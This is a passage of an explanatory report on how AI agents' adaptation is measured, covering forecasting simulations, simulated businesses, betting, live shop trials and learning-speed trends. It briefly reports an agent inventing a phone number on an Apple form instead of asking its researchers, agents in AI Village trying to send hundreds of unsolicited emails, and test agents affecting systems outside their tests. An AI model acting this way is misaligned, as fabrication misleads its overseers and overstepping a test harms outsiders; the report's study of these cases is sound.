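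Similar tests suggest that notes on a single question are of limited use. In Forecast-Dojo, carrying a notebook from one date to the next improved forecasts for only six of the 12 models, though it reduced research costs by a median of 24%. Tao and colleagues found that notes worked about as well as rereading all the evidence and needed half as many input tokens. FutureSim's agents may benefit more from notes because they have too much material to reread and can carry lessons from one question to another.

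Giving every agent the same weak starting forecasts comes closest to a fair comparison. From that start, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly improved. None reached a score of zero, even though they saw their negative scores as questions resolved. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6 scored above zero when they began with their own forecasts, so they would probably have done better to discard the ones they were given on the first day.

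Goel and colleagues conclude that agents become anchored to bad forecasts. But this experiment used their improved harness, whose published instructions tell agents not to redo a forecast from scratch unless they find specific new evidence. An agent that followed this rule would keep many bad forecasts, so the result may reflect the instructions as much as the models' ability to adapt. Repeating the experiment without that rule would take little work compared with developing a new benchmark.

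None of the controls isolates what agents learn from seeing the answers. Researchers could test this by letting the news arrive as usual but hiding the correct answers and scores. If agents then did equally well, their improvement would come from reading the news rather than from learning about their own mistakes. The news would still reveal many of the answers, so this would test the value of getting feedback on forecasts more than the value of knowing the outcomes. Testing whether an agent gets better at learning would take several simulations of different periods.

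FutureSim's openness makes such comparisons harder, because each agent decides which questions to revise and when. One agent can do worse than another because it updates its beliefs badly or because it never looks at the right question. Goel and colleagues checked the 46 questions on which every model made at least one revision and found the same ranking. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by having every agent forecast on the same dates, but their test can't measure how well an agent chooses what to focus on.

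### Comparison with prediction markets

Some of FutureSim's questions also had markets on Polymarket, where prices reflect the combined judgement of bettors. GPT 5.5 was sometimes ahead of the market, including on the Super Bowl, where people traded about $700 million, and on the second round of Portugal's presidential election. On Nepal's prime minister, its forecast moved in the same direction as the market but slightly later. It did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and on a British parliamentary election in Gorton and Denton.

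These are a few chosen examples, and any forecaster will beat a market on some questions by luck. Markets did better in larger comparisons. In Forecast-Dojo, the best of the 12 models had an error of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. All the models that Tao and colleagues tested also did worse than the market.

In the cases where a model was furthest behind, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the model didn't have as to misreading the information it did have. Changing the search service also affected the results more than changing the model did. An agent can therefore look slow to adapt when it hasn't received the news. For example, FutureSim's archive leaves out social media, which may explain why GPT 5.5 lagged on Nepal.

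Specialised systems seem to do better. According to Hindustan Times, some combine models from several companies or use data that ordinary models can't reach. FutureSearch's system had earned 6% since June on $100,000 of bets, and one developer at another company had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That return is among the highest in the history of Kalshi, a prediction market, so it's probably a poor guide to what such systems usually earn.

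An agent that can see a crowd's forecast may also rely on it instead of reasoning independently. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together and showed each one the average forecast. Their forecasts moved closer together, even though the scoring rewarded an agent only for beating the others. When the copies worked alone, their forecasts drifted apart. Tao and colleagues hide market prices from their agents to prevent copying.

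### Limits of the test

The questions all come from one news organisation, and half of them concern politics or war. An agent that adapts well to this news might not adapt well in medicine or business. Other researchers can test whether it does, because the environment accepts any collection of dated questions and articles. They can also replace the questions as newer models come out with knowledge cutoffs after March 2026.

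Another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, decides whether a submitted answer matches the correct one. It is instructed to accept "David Raya" when the recorded answer is "Raya" but to reject "a goalkeeper". Such judgements are usually easy, and each mistake changes accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. But if it were consistently too strict about how one model writes names, it could distort comparisons between models.

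Most questions don't separate the leading agents by accuracy. In the improved harness, there were 229 questions on which none of the four best models ended with the correct answer as its first choice, and 33 on which all four did. Only the other 68 separate them, although the Brier skill score can still show differences in confidence on the rest.

Some of those 229 questions may be impossible to answer in advance. Others are probably answerable, since GPT 5.5 got about 103 questions right when it answered each one afresh, slightly more than the 101 that at least one of the four models solved. Nobody knows what score a perfect forecaster could achieve with these articles, so it is hard to say how much of the possible improvement an agent has made.

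FutureSim tests only forecasting, but agents in most jobs also need to judge what would happen after each action they could choose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought the systems were improving but still behind the best human forecasters. An agent could therefore do very well in FutureSim and still judge its own decisions poorly.

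## Simulated businesses and live deployments

Agents in FutureSim can forecast events such as a price war, but their actions can't cause them. Researchers can use a simulated business or a live deployment to test how agents handle the consequences of their own decisions.

Suppose a café owner wants to know whether an agent could set her prices. Her records show how many cups of coffee she sold at $4, but not how many she would have sold at $5. She could build a simulation in which a formula gives the sales at each price, or she could let the agent change the real price. She can rerun the simulation many times, but its customers will only react in the ways she wrote into the formula. Real customers may react in ways she didn't expect, but the trial will take months, she can't repeat the same week at the old price, and the agent's mistakes can lose her money.

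### CEO-Bench, 500 days at a software company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

The agent has 34 tools, which it uses by writing Python programs. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can also search a 19-table database of records such as subscriptions, payments and support requests.

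The simulation has 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality standard that rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product meets their standard and cancel if no plan meets it when their next bill is due. The agent can't see budgets, standards or satisfaction, so it has to infer them from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network.

Many effects are also delayed. If the agent cuts spending on customer support, it saves money the same day but may lose customers weeks later. By then it may have changed its prices too, which makes it hard to tell why the customers left.

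The market changes throughout the run. Customers' preferences drift, the economy grows and shrinks, and a competitor keeps raising the quality that customers expect. Some of these increases follow a schedule. Others depend on the agent's progress, and in the standard setting each of these equals 20% to 50% of the agent's total improvement in quality so far. The competitor is slower to copy improvements made for a particular group of customers.

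At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the agent's history and leaves only its instructions and a memory file the agent can edit. This happens about 70 times in a full run, so the agent has to write down what it learns or work it out again from the database.

### A nearly fixed strategy beat every agent

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished any run with more than the initial $1 million. The table includes those three, some of the others and a simple rule-based player that uses no language model.

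| Player | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based player | $15,756,408 | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

A model's best run can be a poor guide to its usual performance. Sol made more than $11 million in one of its three runs and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulation's chance events, so luck in the market probably explains little of this difference.

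The rule-based player keeps its prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed. It concentrates its advertising and product development on a few groups of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. The comparison makes the agents look worse than it should, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of the rule in the simulator and reported the best one, while the agents had to manage the company without practice runs.

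The results also changed greatly between versions of the paper. In June, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all above the rule-based player's score. In the later version, all three are below it, and GPT-5.5's best result is $33,260. The rule-based player's score is the same in both versions, which suggests that the agents' runs or harness changed rather than the simulated market, unless the researchers didn't rerun that player. In the June version, some of Fable 5's requests had gone to Opus 4.8. Scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

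### Whether final cash measures adaptation

Final cash depends on the model's existing business knowledge, its planning, what it learned during the run, and luck. The rule-based player made almost $16 million with very little adaptation, so a high score isn't good evidence that an agent adapted. Adaptation may matter more at higher scores. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could earn at most about $2.2 billion, but this estimate is loose.

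Some agents clearly did learn about their market. On day 231, Opus 4.8 compared customers who had joined in the first 70 days with later ones. On one plan, about 3% of the early customers had cancelled at renewal, compared with 48% of the later ones. Opus used these rates to forecast the next week's income. Nobody had told it about this pattern, and it couldn't have known the rates before the run.

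Chen and colleagues also looked for behaviour that distinguished strong models from weak ones. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent more of their advertising money on the best channel for each group than the 20% expected from guessing. They were also better at predicting the company's cash four weeks ahead. These averages show that the two models knew more about the market, but not when they learned it. The agent can discover which channel is best only during the run, so plotting the share of money spent on that channel each week would give a learning curve.

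According to The Decoder, the June version also measured how quickly models noticed a competitor's move. That measure comes closest to measuring adaptation, but the later version's comparison leaves it out. The comparison keeps a much weaker measure of planning, a count of how often the word "if" appears in the agents' notes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better in an experiment that removed the competitor. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty. But the competitor also makes customers harder to please, so removing it makes the market easier as well as more stable. A fairer comparison would include a market where customers' expectations are high from the first day and stay high.

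Another experiment cut the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models tested made a profit. Preferences and the economy have little time to change in 50 days, so poor adaptation to slow changes can't be the main reason for these losses. The agents may have spent money badly from the start, or their spending may not have had enough time to pay off.

Scoring by final cash also rewards planning for the end of the test. In their best runs, Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of its run. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. An owner who wanted the company to survive would probably prefer Fable's company to Sol's by more than the $1.3 million difference in their cash.

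Because a simulation can be copied, researchers could measure adaptation much more directly. They could copy the company on day 100, let the agent keep managing one copy, and hold prices and budgets fixed in the other. If both copies ended with the same amount of cash, the agent's changes after day 100 did not improve the company's final cash balance. In a third copy, a fresh agent could take over with the database but without the memory file. If it did as well as the original agent, the experience recorded in the file made no difference to performance.

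CEO-Bench is well suited to these controls because different parts of the simulation draw their random numbers separately. For example, changing prices doesn't alter which customer groups the agent would find through market research. The copies would therefore differ mainly because of the agents' decisions.

The harness would have to stay the same in every copy. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than in the benchmark's own simple harness. The researchers suspect this was due to the instructions in Claude Code and Codex, which are meant for software engineering.

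### A vending machine with dishonest suppliers

The simulated business in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is much smaller. The agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, and its score is its bank balance at the end. The run stops early if the agent can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

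Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the terms of a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Demand depends on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

In late September 2026, these were the four highest average balances over five runs:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
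| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. Astra earned about a quarter of that.

Andon Labs built the test to measure coherence, meaning whether an agent can manage the business sensibly for a whole year. The best models use their tools at a steady rate and find good prices. But an agent could do both and remain coherent without improving, for example if it negotiated no better in December than in January.

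Some models rank very differently in the two simulated businesses. Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than Sol at running the vending machine, but Sol's best result in CEO-Bench was about 160 times as high as Opus 4.7's. Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with a best run. Success also requires different things in each business, since a vending machine can earn steadily from the first weeks, while NovaMind has to make large investments long before they pay off. A good score in one simulated business is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well in another, and presumably weaker evidence that it would do well in a real one.

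Chen and colleagues also criticise using a language model to play the suppliers, because it may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. They avoid this by using explicit rules for almost everything in CEO-Bench. The disadvantage is that nothing can happen unless the designers wrote a rule for it. For example, NovaMind's product has only a quality score, so an agent can't invent a new feature.

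Competition between agents can produce changes that nobody scripted. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. Competition makes adaptation more useful, but it also makes an agent's score depend on which rivals it faces.

In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of machines supplied by a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Here too, a simple rule-based system for controlling stock did better than four of the five agents.

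### KellyBench, betting through a football season

A test can also use real events but let the agent's decisions affect how much money it has. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) has agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The results and odds are real, and as in FutureSim the agent can't change them, but a large loss leaves it with less to bet the following week.

The season has 120 matchdays. On each one, the agent sees the fixtures and odds, can improve its prediction model, and places at least one bet. It then receives the results and new player statistics. It also has match data going back to 1993.

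The benchmark's name comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. If p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each pound bet, the rule is to bet this fraction of the available money:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Suppose a winning bet pays a profit of £1.20 for each pound, and the agent thinks the team has a 50% chance of winning. The rule gives f = (0.60 − 0.50) / 1.20, or about 8.3%. If the agent is right and makes 120 such bets, one after another, its money will typically grow by about 65%. If the true chance is 45%, five percentage points below its estimate, the agent will typically lose about 45% of its money on the same bets.

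The agents lost money in 22 of 25 runs, and every model lost money on average. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average return of −8%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 research papers on betting, or running it in Claude Code, didn't help.

The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% makes it hard to earn a profit, but the models could easily have lost less. The rules allow very small bets, so someone who bet a penny on every matchday would lose at most £1.20 of the starting £220, or about 0.5%, and would beat every model's average. The bookmakers' odds may be too accurate for anyone to beat with this data, but an agent could still learn from its losses that it had no advantage and bet less.

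Grady and colleagues found that the models adapted poorly after failures. The researchers also had experts from betting funds write a 52-point list for grading the strategies, since luck can greatly affect one season's profit. Opus 4.6 got the highest grade, only 26.5%, although GPT-5.4 lost less money. These results date from April 2026, so they may not apply to newer models.

The season was also over before companies released these models, so their training data may have included some results. Their losses suggest that this didn't help them much. To test adaptation more directly, researchers could copy an agent's prediction model and betting rules halfway through the season and keep the copy fixed while the agent continued to revise its own. They could then compare the profits each version made betting on the same matches.

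### Project Vend, a shop with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop began as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic concludes that Claudius did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

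The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But many things had changed at once:

| What changed | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 |
| The tools | Customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost |
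| The instructions | Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer |
| Other agents | A "CEO" agent set targets, and another agent designed merchandise |
| Equipment | Andon Labs bought a machine for engraving metal cubes |
| The customers | Employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts |

The shop as a whole learned from experience, but most of the adaptation seems to have come from the staff, who decided what the agent should remember. In the first phase, Claudius quoted prices without research and kept making expensive mistakes. The staff then wrote the lesson into its instructions, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

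The new models may also have helped, but it's unclear from the trial how much. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by running the new model with the old tools and instructions, ideally while another shop used the new tools and instructions.

The "CEO" agent probably contributed little. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the CEO agent. The two agents shared many weaknesses, probably because they ran on the same model.

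Real customers also created problems that a designer would probably not put into a simulation. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and the CEO agent were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. People still had to handle situations like this, deliver the goods and fill the shelves.

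Live trials can make later simulations more realistic. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven agent-run vending machines across several offices (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). It drew on these deployments when it added dishonest suppliers and late deliveries to Vending-Bench 2.

Its trials have since grown. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where Luna has $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. The rent alone comes to $270,000 over the three-year lease, whereas Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265.

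### Five criteria and an app

Kapoor and colleagues call trials of this kind open-world evaluations. They classify a test by five criteria:

1. The agent works with live users, services or platforms.
2. The task would take a person days or weeks and has many connected steps.
3. There are only one or a few tasks, so researchers can study each closely.
4. People may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested.
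5. Researchers judge the agent mainly by reading records of what it did, not by a single score.

A test doesn't have to meet all five criteria. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's C compiler experiment, even though the agents worked in an isolated environment, because it was one long task that people examined in detail.

In their own experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were more interested in whether the agent could handle accounts, forms and Apple's review than in the programming. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that supports long tasks and web browsing.

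The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, write a privacy policy and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision.

The agent adapted in a small way during the waiting period. Without being asked, it began delegating the checks to helper agents and writing shorter daily notes, and the cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. Unlike the improvements in Project Vend, this change came from the agent itself. However, this is a single case, and a better harness would have avoided most of the cost from the beginning.

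People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or technical problems. The fifth was because the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. After asking for help, it found another stored key and continued.

The records also showed that when Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking the researchers. The final result would have hidden this. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple still approved the app, which also had a sound switch that did nothing.

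Kapoor and colleagues accept that such experiments have serious limits. Researchers usually run them only once or a few times, and two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so the results can't rank models reliably. A single success shows that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. Human help makes it hard to tell how much the agent contributed, and even careful readers can miss important events in long records. The internet also changes, so a later agent may find a description of the task online.

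Live deployments also pose a risk to people who never agreed to take part. Kapoor and colleagues mention that agents in AI Village, a long-running public experiment, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In several incidents in 2026, agents being tested affected computer systems outside the test. Kapoor and colleagues noticed the invented phone number only afterwards, so they recommend having a second agent watch for problems as they happen.

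### Measuring adaptation in a live trial

The main difficulty in measuring Claudius's adaptation is the lack of a comparison. It can't run the same shop for the same months without its memories. If its profits rise, it may have learned something, or demand for snacks may have increased.

Companies with several similar shops could avoid this problem. Andon Labs could erase the agents' notes every week at a randomly chosen group of its machines and let the agents at the others keep theirs. Every few months, it could switch which group keeps its notes, so that neither condition always had the busiest offices. All the agents would need the same model, tools and instructions throughout.

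With only seven machines, a few large orders could still decide the result, so the trial might have to last a year or more. Erasing all of an agent's notes could also leave customers without goods they had already paid for, so Andon Labs would have to keep records of orders and debts and erase only what the agent had learned about running the shop.

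## Turning adaptation scores into a trend over time

A trial like the vending machine one could show how much one generation of agents gains from keeping its notes. To find out whether agents are getting better at adapting, Andon Labs would have to repeat it with newer models over several years. If the gain doubled, the newer agents might be learning twice as well, or they might have had better tools or a year in which customers' tastes were easier to work out.

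### What a trend needs

The tasks have to offer a similar amount to learn every year. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment and only secondarily on the learner. An agent soon masters a job in which the same few situations keep coming up, but it improves more slowly and for longer when much of the work consists of rare situations. An agent that moved from the first kind of job to the second would seem to have become a slower learner, even if it had not changed.

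Agents also need comparable starting points and room to improve. Newer models tend to start with higher scores, so raw gains could fall even as agents get better at learning. Normalized gain, which divides the raw gain by the room left to improve, helps until that room is nearly gone. This can happen quickly. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in eight months.

Every score needs a stated harness and budget. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports a score of 88.0 for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Anthropic's system card lists about 81 to 83 on a different harness. The lower score narrows or reverses GPT-5.5's lead over the Claude models. If a trend used the first harness one year and the second the next, it would show a decline of five to seven points for an unchanged model. The unit of the budget matters too, because a fast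 model can make more attempts than a slow one in two hours of running time.

Apparent progress can also be due to chance. If one model gains 10 ± 4 points and its successor gains 13 ± 4, the two may learn equally well. Repeating the runs narrows those margins, but long tests are expensive to repeat.

### EdgeBench's doubling every three months

*EdgeBench* appears to report the first published trend in adaptation. To compare how fast models learn rather than how much they know at the start, it used 18 of its 134 tasks, chosen because models got similar scores on their first attempt, with an average of 6.87 ± 0.97. It gave models released between September 2025 and May 2026 three two-hour runs per task and defined learning speed as the average rise in score.

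*EdgeBench* then took the top two models at each release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their learning speeds. On that line, learning speed doubles about every three months. ByteDance's shorter summary makes the slightly weaker claim that the speed "approaches" such a doubling.

Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is three doublings, so these two models alone imply a doubling every 74 days. The fitted line also includes the other leading models, so it doesn't have to match the two endpoints. The difference becomes large if the trend is extended for a year, with growth of about 31 times if learning speed doubles every 74 days and 16 times if it doubles every three months.

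The design's strengths are that every model gets the same tasks and that the researchers checked whether newer models simply submitted more often. Submission rates rose only for the GPT models, while later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements.

But an eightfold rise can come from a small first number. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-5-Codex gained 3 points and GPT-5.5 gained 24. If the first gain was actually 4 points, the rise is sixfold and the doubling time is 85 days. If it was 2 points, the rise is twelvefold and the doubling time is 62 days. A one-point error in the first model's gain would therefore change the estimated doubling time by more than a week in either direction.

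The trend also can't continue for long on this measure. If the 6.87 is on EdgeBench's usual scale of 0 to 100, no model can gain more than about 93 points. With the invented figures, one more doubling would bring the gain to 48 points and a second to 96, which is over that limit. The growth would have to slow within about six months, even if agents kept getting better at learning.

Equal gains in score also don't always mean equal progress, so a system that gains twice as many points can have learned much more or much less than twice as much. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of their radii. Raising the score from 1 to 2 is trivial, but a rise from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record.

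Systems with similar first scores may still differ in prior knowledge. Two programmers might each submit a rough first version worth 7 points. One already knows the best algorithm and spends two hours writing it, while the other has to discover it by experiment. The first will probably gain more, although she learned less. Newer models may likewise start with more knowledge of how to finish a task, even if no model can solve it at the first attempt.

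A comparison with fresh starts would help separate the two, but the researchers made one only for Claude Opus 4.8. To extend it to the trend, they could give every model its two hours both as one continuous run and as several short attempts, with no memory carried over between attempts. If the advantage of the continuous run also doubled every three months, the evidence for faster learning would be much stronger.

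The harness is less of a concern when comparing the endpoints, since both are OpenAI models that ran in Codex. Models from other companies ran in Claude Code, and a longer context alone raised Opus 4.8's two-hour score by 5.8 points on another set of tasks. Some of the improvement along the fitted line could therefore come from longer contexts or better software, which is still progress for users but doesn't necessarily mean the models learn better.

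### Looking for independent checks

As of late November 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the doubling. ByteDance has released the evaluation software and 51 of the 134 tasks, including all eight games but only four of the 39 science tasks. Anyone who wants results on the full set has to contact the company. Outsiders could measure a trend on the public tasks, and even a rough match to the reported doubling would be useful.

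*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed EdgeBench's published curves together with results from a similar benchmark, AutoLab. It found that models with similar early scores can improve by very different amounts later, which casts doubt on the two-hour window. The paper did not test the doubling.

The clearest case is formal mathematics. Averaging the published scores for the eight public tasks gives the following:

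| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.7 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.7 | 49.0 |

A test that stopped after two hours would show a tie. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because Opus leads 55.0 to 50.0 after 12 hours on all 13 mathematics tasks. A trend based on two-hour runs of 18 tasks could look quite different with another 18 tasks or longer runs.

Zheng and colleagues also found that later gains came from fewer models. On average across ten task categories, 83% of models improved in the first interval studied and 48% in the last. Learning speed in the first two hours may therefore be a poor predictor of which agents will still be improving on the second day.

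Liu and colleagues offer a different yardstick. Suppose one group has ten independent attempts at a task and another has one. The best of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the larger group wins with a probability of 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings, such odds correspond to a lead of 400 points. In general, the best of n independent attempts leads the best of m by

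400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many fresh attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task, however the task is scored, as long as ties are rare. If an agent gains more than 400 points from ten times as many tokens, building on its earlier work improves its score more than starting again would.

They applied this to four agents on 14 problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents scored above the 400-point line early on, but in the combined results all four were below it at the largest budgets. On a programming contest problem, the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

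This is consistent with EdgeBench's finding that Opus did better in one 12-hour run than in six fresh starts, because continuous work can help up to some point and hurt after that. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues found that splitting the 100 million tokens into three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

The four agents use models from about the same time, so these results don't show a trend, but they suggest a good way to measure one. For each new model, researchers could find the token budget at which further work stops being better than a fresh start. If that budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens over a few years, agents would be learning usefully for ten times as long. Unlike a gain in points, this measure has no built-in maximum.

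### When the questions have to change

EdgeBench can reuse the same tasks for years if they stay secret and hard enough. A test that uses news needs new questions because newer models learn the answers in training, so Goel and colleagues plan to keep updating FutureSim's questions and articles for new models.

Suppose model A, whose training data end in November 2025, answers 25% of the questions correctly on a winter window that starts in January 2026. Model B's data end in May 2026, and it scores 30% on a summer window that starts in July. B seems to have improved on A by five percentage points.

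Part of this could be chance. With 330 questions in each window, the margin of error for the difference is about seven points. Evaluators would need roughly 600 questions per window to clearly distinguish a five-point lead from chance. The summer questions may also have been easier, for example because more of them concerned elections with a clear favourite.

Testing both models on the same window would remove the difference in difficulty. B can't take the winter test, because its training data may contain the answers. A can take the summer test, but its knowledge would be seven months old instead of one month old. It may lack facts such as who the ministers are or which wars have ended. FutureSim's agents can look up these facts in the archive, but they have to identify what is missing and spend time searching for it.

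Say A scores 20% in the summer, ten points behind B. B's six months of newer data explain six of those points if each month of missing knowledge lowers a score by one point, and three if it lowers a score by half a point. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which rate is right.

More windows wouldn't settle the matter. If both models took an autumn test three months later, their knowledge would be three months further out of date, so both scores would fall by the same amount and B would still lead by ten points. To measure directly how much old knowledge lowers a score, researchers would need two versions of one model with different cutoffs, which usually only its developer could provide. Without those, they could follow A's decline over many windows and assume that the questions are not getting harder or easier on average.

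Someone choosing a forecaster in July should keep this penalty, because A is out of date, but someone asking whether B is better at adapting should try to remove it.

### The cost of each remedy

Test designers have four main ways to make editions comparable:

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some tasks the same in every edition | Differences in difficulty | The shared tasks can leak or become too easy |
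| Rerun older models on the new edition | Differences in difficulty | New runs for every old model, if it is still available, and a penalty for old knowledge |
| Start each test equally long after the model's knowledge cutoff | Differences in the age of knowledge | Many windows, which may differ in difficulty |
| Report the gain over a run without experience | Much of the effect of knowledge and difficulty | At least twice as many runs and a larger margin of error |

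*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) shows how shared tasks can link older and newer scores. It tracks the quality-adjusted price of AI services, which requires comparing models tested on different benchmarks. It starts with ten anchor benchmarks that connect older and newer models and still distinguish between the recent ones. It fits a scale to these alone before adding the rest, so that a new benchmark with few results can't distort the link between older and newer models. It also checks its results with a different set of anchors in case models had seen some of the questions.

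Past news can't serve as an anchor for a model trained on it. A forecasting test could instead use invented events, such as new runs of a strategy game, or have people answer a sample of the questions in every window. People have no knowledge cutoff, so a fall in their scores would suggest the questions had become harder. They would have to answer while the events were still unfolding, which would make the human comparison slow and expensive.

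Equal gaps are easier to arrange, and the example above already has them, since A and B each started about a month after their cutoffs. The difference between winter and summer remains a problem. Averaging over several windows would reduce it, but researchers want each model's results when only a few months of suitable news are available. Developers also don't always state exactly when a model's training data end.

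The best way to track adaptation over time is to report each model's gain, the difference between its scores with and without experience, because both runs start with the same knowledge and face the same questions. The gain may still fall in a quiet season because there is less to learn. Each score also has a margin of error, which is about five points for an accuracy of 25% on 330 questions. Comparing the gains of two models involves four such scores, so the margin would be about nine points if their errors were independent. Asking the same questions with and without experience should reduce this margin, but a small improvement would still be hard to detect.

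A good forecasting test would probably use equal gaps, measure gains, and rerun one or two older models in each window to check the result. FutureSim has the components for such a test, but its existing comparison with fresh attempts covers only GPT 5.5.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Researchers who track general ability have met the same problem, since most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

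score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model is tested only on the first and scores 27%, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A middle model scores 50% on the first benchmark and 27% on the second, so the second is one unit harder. A new model is tested only on the second and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. The new model is therefore three units above the old one. The two can be compared without a shared test because the middle model was tested on both benchmarks.

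Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because too little overlap makes the links unreliable. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

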